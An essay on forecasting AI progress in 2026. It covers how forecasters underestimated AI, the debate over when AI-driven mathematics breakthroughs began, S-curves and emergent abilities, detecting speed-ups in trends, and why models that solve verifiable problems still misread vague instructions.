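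Benjamin Todd checked whether forecasters in general had done better by scoring 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most and had forecast that by the end of 2026 models would score 32% on the original FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers. Models reached 94% by September.

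That miss looks smaller when measured in time rather than percentage points. Suppose that scores on a benchmark follow an S-curve and climb from 10% to 90% in one year. Going from 32% to 94% on that curve takes a little under ten months. Since models also reached 94% about three months before the end of the year, Todd would have been roughly a year late. A year's error is modest for a technology forecast, but it's enough for a warning to come after the event it was meant to predict.

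The ranking is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears. The forecasts cover the same 18 months, and many of them erred in the same direction because progress was faster than expected. Company leaders benefit from sounding bullish and would have made bullish forecasts whether or not fast progress was likely. They scored well in a period of fast progress, and only a slower period could show whether they would have noticed the slowdown.

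### Which day it happened

People who agree that mathematics changed in 2026 still disagree about when.

| Candidate date | What happened | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, on how often one distance can recur among points in a plane | A model already on sale could do it too |
| 1 August | OpenAI's Astra solved ten major problems | Earlier models could solve at least one of them |
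| 6 October | OpenAI published results on 372 problems | OpenAI chose to publish them together |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis fell | Most of the surge had already happened |

By early August, Quanta Magazine (2026) had reported that many mathematicians spoke of a "phase transition". Two months later, others, quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, said that 6 October was obviously the most significant moment in the history of mathematics.

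The earlier dates share a weakness, which is that models may have had the ability before anyone tried to use it. After OpenAI announced the unit-distance result, a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already buy, to reproduce it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that nobody can credit such a result to a better model without running older models as controls. The same thing happened in August. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes observers who pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. Mowshowitz calls this a "proofs overhang", meaning a stock of problems that models could already solve but nobody had thought to give them.

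Reproducing a result is easier than finding it. Someone who reruns an older model knows that the problem has an answer, chose it because it had been solved, and may know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. A fair control would give the older model all 4,000 problems without hints and compare the success rates. Outsiders can't do that because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, OpenAI hasn't published which problems its model failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) similarly calls the results up to July an "existence proof". They show that AI can make highly significant contributions, but not how often it does.

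The overhang disappeared quickly once people noticed it, because using the models was cheap. The text the model generated in finding Astra's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, each solution took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. At such prices, a company can try every problem it can list, so a gradual rise in ability may show up as hundreds of results in one afternoon.

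### Why a growth curve hides its turning point

Turning points in AI are harder to date because exponential growth, the pattern people most often see in the field, multiplies by the same factor in every period and so has no bend. Where it appears to bend on a chart depends on how many years the chart covers. On a ten-year chart, growth seems to turn sharply upwards around year eight. On a twenty-year chart, year eight looks flat and the turn seems to come around year eighteen.

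An S-curve has an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, where growth is fastest. Growth slows afterwards, so an inflection point in the strict sense is almost the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that AI is approaching one. Finding it in advance requires knowing the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, shows how little a ceiling affects early growth. If the curve starts at 1, grows at a rate of 1 per year and has a ceiling of *K*, its height after *t* years is *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−*t*)). The table compares ceilings of 100 and 1,000 with growth that has no ceiling.

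| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 129 | 148 |
| 7 | 91.7 | 523 | 1,097 |

After two years the curves with ceilings have reached 6.9 and 7.3, a gap of 6%. METR's estimates of time horizons often have intervals whose upper bound is four times the lower bound, so measurements of that quality could not tell the curves apart. Yet the lower curve reaches its inflection point at year 4.6, at a height of 50, and the higher one at year 6.9, at a height of 500. The gap becomes hard to miss only in about year four, when the lower curve has nearly reached its inflection point.

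Fitting the wrong kind of curve can produce a badly wrong forecast. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 2,000 years of accelerating population growth. Newsbomb's *Μια ανατριχιαστική μαθηματική εξίσωση προέβλεψε την «ακριβή ημερομηνία»* recounts that their formula gave Friday 13 November 2026 as doomsday, the day the curve reached infinity. The researchers knew that the trend could not last until then. Growth slowed, and the day passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

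djbinder's list at least has a ceiling, since nobody can solve more than 100 of its 100 problems. That doesn't settle when the pace will peak. The problems left over may be much harder than those that fell, and in September Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but expected it to.

### How a measure can create a jump

The number of solved problems can jump even if ability rises steadily. Suppose that the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an AI solves every problem below its own level, which rises by 1 every six months. At level 7 it has solved none of the problems, at level 8 it has solved 2, at level 9 it has solved 16 and at level 10 it has solved 50. Someone who tracked only the count would report a sudden surge, although the AI's level rose at the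 same rate throughout.

Researchers argued about this effect long before the surge. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities that small models lack and large ones have. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. The finding worried people who wanted warning signs, because it meant a dangerous ability might appear in the next model without any trace in the last one.

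In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring made improvement look sudden. If a four-digit answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 6%. At 70% per digit it scores 24%, and at 90% it scores 66%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

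Wei answered that for many tasks people care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. They found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So some of the jumps seem to be real. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in the same year that a jump can still be predictable. When they trained small models on the task itself, the jump came earlier, and in some cases they could forecast it from models that had used a quarter of the computing power.

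When looking for warning signs, it helps to track a partial-credit measure alongside an all-or-nothing one. A famous conjecture is an all-or-nothing test, because a proof with a gap in it doesn't settle the question. Easier measures had been rising for years. As Litt points out, AI couldn't reliably add two numbers three years before it was settling major questions, with the Olympiad medals in between. Mathematicians therefore had some reason to expect that open problems would be next, but they couldn't tell from that record whether it would take one year or ten.

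### How long it takes to confirm a change of speed

To test whether progress has changed speed, analysts usually fit one straight line to a trend, then two lines that meet at a break, and check whether the second fit is better by enough to justify its extra parameters. Epoch AI published such an analysis in December 2025 using its capabilities index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The best fit had a break in April 2024, 20 months before publication. The frontier advanced almost twice as fast after the break, which roughly coincided with companies' turn to models that reason at length before answering.

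Some of that delay is unavoidable. For example, suppose an index rises by one point a month, with one new model a month whose score is typically about three points off the trend. An analyst fits a line to the scores since a suspected break and concludes that the rise has sped up if the new slope exceeds the old one by two standard errors, the usual threshold. An analyst who has no date in mind and picks the most striking one should require about three standard errors, because some date will always look striking by chance.

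| New speed, compared with the old | Months of data needed, if the date was suspected in advance | Months needed, if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20 | 25 |
| 1.5 times | 13 | 16 |
| 2 times | 8 | 10 |
| 3 times | 5 | 7 |

These figures are on the low side, because after that many months the test still has only about an even chance of detecting the change. Better measurement that halved the scatter of the scores would shorten the wait by only a little over a third. Anthropic had the same difficulty judging whether its own progress had doubled in speed.

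The surge in mathematics was large enough to confirm without any of this. At the old average of about 0.9 solutions a year, the chance of four or more in a given half-year was about 1 in 800, so four would already have been strong evidence of a change. People noticed the surge within weeks, but they could not predict when it would come and still don't know when models first became able to produce such solutions.

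### Famous proofs and misread requests

While AI was solving these problems, coding agents were still misreading incomplete instructions, as the TiGanEval results from that October showed. It seems odd that AI can settle questions that people had failed to answer for a century and still fail to work out what a shop owner wants.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a partial explanation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They have begun testing agents on long, messy work, including open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Those agents predate the flagship models of late 2026, and METR's staff have since rated newer models close to acceptable on somewhat similar work, so the chasm may be narrower than that result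 suggests.

A way of checking answers gives a model an accurate reward for every attempt in training, and later lets a company run the model many times and keep what works. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems includes a program written for each problem that can recognise a correct solution, even though nobody has found one yet. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 98% chance that 200 attempts will produce a solution the program can confirm. Without the program, the company would have, on average, four right answers and 196 wrong ones, with no way to tell which were right.

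There is no such program for checking whether a model understood what a user meant. The user is the only reliable checker and won't look at 200 versions of a report. Training has the same problem, because a grader who doesn't know what the user wanted will sometimes reward the wrong interpretation.

Repeated attempts probably do not fully explain the solutions, because three hours of computing for each is too little for an enormous search. Some experts also thought that some of the proofs took more than persistence. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his appeared in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

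The request also differs, because a well-posed conjecture fully specifies what would count as success. OpenAI removed any remaining doubt about what it wanted by telling the model, in a prompt Mowshowitz quotes, that although a problem might be open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The surge therefore tested technical ability with almost no need to interpret anyone, so the same models could still do poorly on vague instructions. At least in one field, a turning point in progress can come before models that clarify what people want.

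More than two dozen Fields medallists argued in an open letter in September that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. If they are right, "solve this conjecture" was an incomplete instruction. A proof of over a hundred pages that nobody can learn from does what the instruction says but misses much of its purpose. This criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI's model, which was told to produce a solution and did. But like the shop owner, mathematicians now have exactly what somebody asked for, and it lacks much of what they wanted.

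A request in mathematics can also go wrong simply because the problem is mistranslated. On 26 November an 18-year-old student in France opened Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work through tens of thousands of open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved, many of them minor. The proof checker Lean confirms that each proof is logically sound, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes cases in which the translation was wrong and an agent produced a valid proof of something other than the intended problem. The site puts such results in a separate category.

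A good human collaborator who found a three-line proof of a famous open problem would suspect a misprint and check with whoever had set it. Testers could look for the clarification sign by slightly altering the statements of open problems so that each becomes trivial, then recording how often an agent submits the trivial proof and how often it points out that the problem is probably not the one intended. Lean would accept the proof whether or not the problem was the intended one, so the test would separate skill at proving things from attention to what somebody wanted proved.
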